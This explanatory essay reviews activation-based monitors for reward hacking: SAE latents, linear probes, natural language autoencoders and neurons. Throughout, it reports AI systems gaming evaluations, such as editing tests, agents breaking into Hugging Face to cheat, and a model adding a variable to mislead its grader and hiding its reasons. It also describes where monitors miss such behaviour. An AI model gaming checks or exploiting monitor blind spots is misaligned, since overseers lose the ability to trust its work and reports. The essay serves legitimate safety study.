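A monitor for phone numbers or legal advice can judge a text by what it contains. That isn't enough to detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. If a developer asks a model to repair a program and the model instead edits the tests until the broken program passes, each line of code may look ordinary. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a more drastic case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to work out how to cheat on an evaluation.

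Whether a model's behavior counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers intended, which the text may not state. Copying a solution from memory is fine if the user only wants working code, but it is a hack if the instructions require the model to solve the problem itself. The same tokens can therefore need different labels in different tasks, so a parser cannot supply the labels.

A model can also hack without mentioning it, or discuss hacking without doing it, such as when it answers a question about exam fraud or notices a loophole and leaves it alone. A latent for cheating could fire in both of these examples, much as Templeton and colleagues warned that a latent for lying can fire on fiction. The hard negatives for this monitor are therefore texts about cheating and transcripts in which the model sees a shortcut but does the task properly.

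### Latents in models trained to hack

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor from SAE latents for three open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B). They first used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, to make versions of each model that hack and versions that don't. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instruction-following examples and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of harmless tasks with answers that exploit how the task is graded. They trained four more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

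The team trained SAEs with 8,000 latents on the last four layers, using activations from the control and hack adapters together. For each token and layer, the monitor puts the latents on a common scale, compresses them into principal components and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of hacking. It averages these probabilities over all the tokens in the answer (or in the reasoning, if the model reasons first), then over the four layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

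Averaging works for a behaviour that runs through a whole answer, but it can miss a hack confined to a few tokens. The principal components also make alarms harder to explain, because each one mixes many latents.

The training labels are a bigger concern. The classifier learned to tell which adapter had produced an activation, so nobody had to label individual answers as hacks. But the two adapters differ in every way their training data do, which may include tone, length and format. A classifier can do well by recognising the style of a fine-tuned model, just as Anthropic's bioweapons classifier picked up on academic formatting.

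To check the monitor against behaviour, Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer gamed the evaluation, for example by stuffing it with keywords. These are the F1 scores when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
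| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor was trained only on the models in the first and last rows, so the other four rows show transfer to models it had not seen. In all three families, its average score also rose with the share of hacking examples, though it levelled off for Qwen. The transfer is modest in scope, because every unseen model was the same base model trained on a new mixture of the same two datasets.

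Wilhelm and colleagues don't report false positive rates, and these can't be calculated from F1 alone. If 50 of 100 answers are hacks, and the monitor catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 5 honest answers, F1 is 0.9 and the false positive rate is 10%. If 90 of the 100 are hacks, and the monitor catches 81 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 10 honest answers, F1 is still 0.9 but the false positive rate is 90%.

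For the same reason, the high scores in the bottom row are weak evidence. If GPT-4o judged 85% of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.92. So the study doesn't establish that the monitor can separate a model's hacks from the same model's honest answers, which is what a developer would need. It also doesn't compare the monitor with a probe on raw activations, so it can't show whether the SAEs helped.

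The signal appeared at different times in different model families. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's scores started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's scores rose late when it had been trained on few hacking examples and were more even when it had been trained on many. A rule that uses only the first 64 tokens could therefore work on Llama but miss much of the signal on Qwen.

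Reasoning before answering also raised the scores of some models whose training data contained 5% or 10% hacking examples, mainly Llama and Falcon. The team suggests that longer reasoning amplifies hacking in models that already tend towards it. Part of the rise could instead come from the difference in text, since the monitor reads the reasoning in one condition and the answer in the other. But the control models' scores stayed low in both conditions, so reasoning text doesn't raise the score in every model.

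### A probe for models that hack unprompted

Goodfire used latents to find personal data for Rakuten, but it read raw activations to detect reward hacking. It studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. None of the models had been fine-tuned to hack for the experiment, but Goodfire found reward hacking in between 50% and 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. For example, the models reasoned about hidden tests, or copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves.

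The team found the direction it monitors by applying difference-in-means, the simple method that did best in *AXBENCH*, to synthetic examples of code. This required no SAE, and reading the direction adds almost no computation. The main alternative is to have a second language model judge each output, which Goodfire considers slow and too expensive for the volume of text that agents produce.

To find out what the direction represents, the team looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another was about an AI system that hid information in an image so that it could appear to solve its task. Because the direction came from code, these passages are good evidence that it represents something as general as gaming a measure. However, the people who wrote them were describing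 cheating, not doing it, so the passages are also evidence that the direction can respond to a description of hacking.

Monitoring only the tokens an agent writes during a task would exclude some of these cases, but it would still include those where the agent considers a hack and rejects it. Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that language models reading the agents' written reasoning missed, and that the probes worked well outside their training data.

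Goodfire suggests using alarms to pause training runs, and to find impossible tasks or broken environments that push models towards hacking. As with the SQL monitor, a larger share of the alarms will be false when hacks are rare, but a search for faulty tasks can tolerate more errors. If the probe flags 80 of 100 attempts at one task, it is worth inspecting that task even if several of the alarms are false.

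Neither study gives developers a reason to prefer latents for monitoring reward hacking. The two studies' results can't be ranked against each other because they start from very different labels. Wilhelm and colleagues used small models they had made to hack, while Goodfire used large models that hacked on their own, which is closer to what a developer would face.

### Turning an activation into a description

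A probe can detect only a concept that someone has chosen, and an SAE is limited to the concepts in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Its natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and generates a description z. The reconstructor takes only z as input and produces an estimate ĥ of h.

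Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the description as right or wrong. As Anthropic explains, the second copy provides an indirect check by working backwards from the text. If it can rebuild the activation, the description must have carried information about it. Training therefore minimises the average squared reconstruction error, and the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

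1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. The result is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the mean, and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect.

The two copies produced nonsense initially, because a language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as an input token. So the team first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

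Training on this objective could in principle lead the two copies to use a private code, in which the descriptions don't mean what they appear to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

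In one case of reward hacking during training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable to the script stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. A latent for cheating could have fired here, but it wouldn't have shown what the variable was for.

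The team tested a similar case by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a random odd number, along with a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention which kind of number to produce, so the descriptions had probably captured information that the model was using. (The behaviour was fragile. It depended on small details of the prompt, and the team had difficulty reproducing it through the public version of the model.)

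### Descriptions against latents in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method directly with an SAE. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained it on invented research about 52 such flaws, and it learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its reasons. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented research, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

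An AI agent then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited the reward model. Agents that could read descriptions and talk to the model succeeded even without access to its training data. Adding SAEs didn't reliably help with any set of tools. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

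This is evidence that a description can express a relation that a dictionary lacks, which detecting reward hacking requires. But the comparison wasn't quite even. Although the researchers trained both tools on general text, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the flaws. A developer auditing a real model could use the same advantage. The descriptions also didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models.

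### False statements, missed statements and cost

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

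Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for statements about the input, which they could check against the text. Nobody can check a statement about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE or a linear probe is much less able to do this.

The study comes closest to testing a monitor in its work on evaluation awareness, which is when a model suspects it is being tested. The team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as positive if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed any suspicion in writing.

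Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, or 4%, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. In both transcripts, the user and the model had been discussing evaluation design, so the method had flagged talk about tests as suspicion of being tested. A monitor for reward hacking would have the same problem with talk about reward hacking.

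The method also missed some of the suspicion that Opus 4.6 openly wrote down in a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. This suspicion took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and the random tokens often fell elsewhere. If a sign of suspicion takes up 2% of a response, 50 random tokens will all miss it 36% of the time. The descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model wrote it. A description that omits a concept is therefore no better than an inactive latent as proof that the model isn't representing that concept.

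Checking every token would take a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing the activations for a 1,000-token reply would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, and agents' transcripts can be much longer. Training is also computationally demanding. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The method is better suited to investigating a suspicious transcript than to finding one among millions.

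### Reading the model's own neurons

A monitor can also use the model's neurons instead of latents, which takes less compute because there is no SAE to train. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A neuron is one of the units inside this block, not an entry of the activation h. It gives one number per token, so a monitor can use it like a latent, without any reconstruction error.

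Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that in 2023, an OpenAI project Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, with later improvements to its design, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When Cammarata made the improved model smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. For example, a small network might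 have one neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how one distinguishes one job from two and how many weak activations one counts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

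*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence from the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

The team had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

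These are good results for descriptions of neurons, but random text is an easy comparison, as it was for SAE labels. Each description also starts from a neuron, while someone building a monitor starts from a concept and has to find a neuron that fires whenever it is present, which may not exist. If a smaller network does have broader neurons, a monitor for a narrow concept would also catch many related texts. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines.

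Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and other researchers think this is normal. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAEs separate concepts more cleanly than neurons do, which also favours latents. However, their test included Gemma 2 2B, and Cammarata's case rests partly on newer and larger models.

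The most practical suggestion from this dispute is to compare latents with neurons, which developers can do without resolving it. Anyone who ranks latents by how well they separate labelled texts can rank neurons on the same texts. If the best neuron does as well as the best latent on new texts, the monitor doesn't need an SAE.

### What laboratories use now

Anthropic's own priorities have moved towards monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to explain models' mechanisms completely, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. (Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.)

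One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for oversight. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations don't depend on what a model writes.

Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, some of them based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is reasonable given the evidence on natural language autoencoders, which can reveal reasoning absent from the output but also produce false statements and miss true ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their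 limits as poorly understood.

Simple probes are useful in production too. In January 2026 Anthropic reported screening first with a probe that takes little compute, so that a larger classifier needs to check only what the probe flags.
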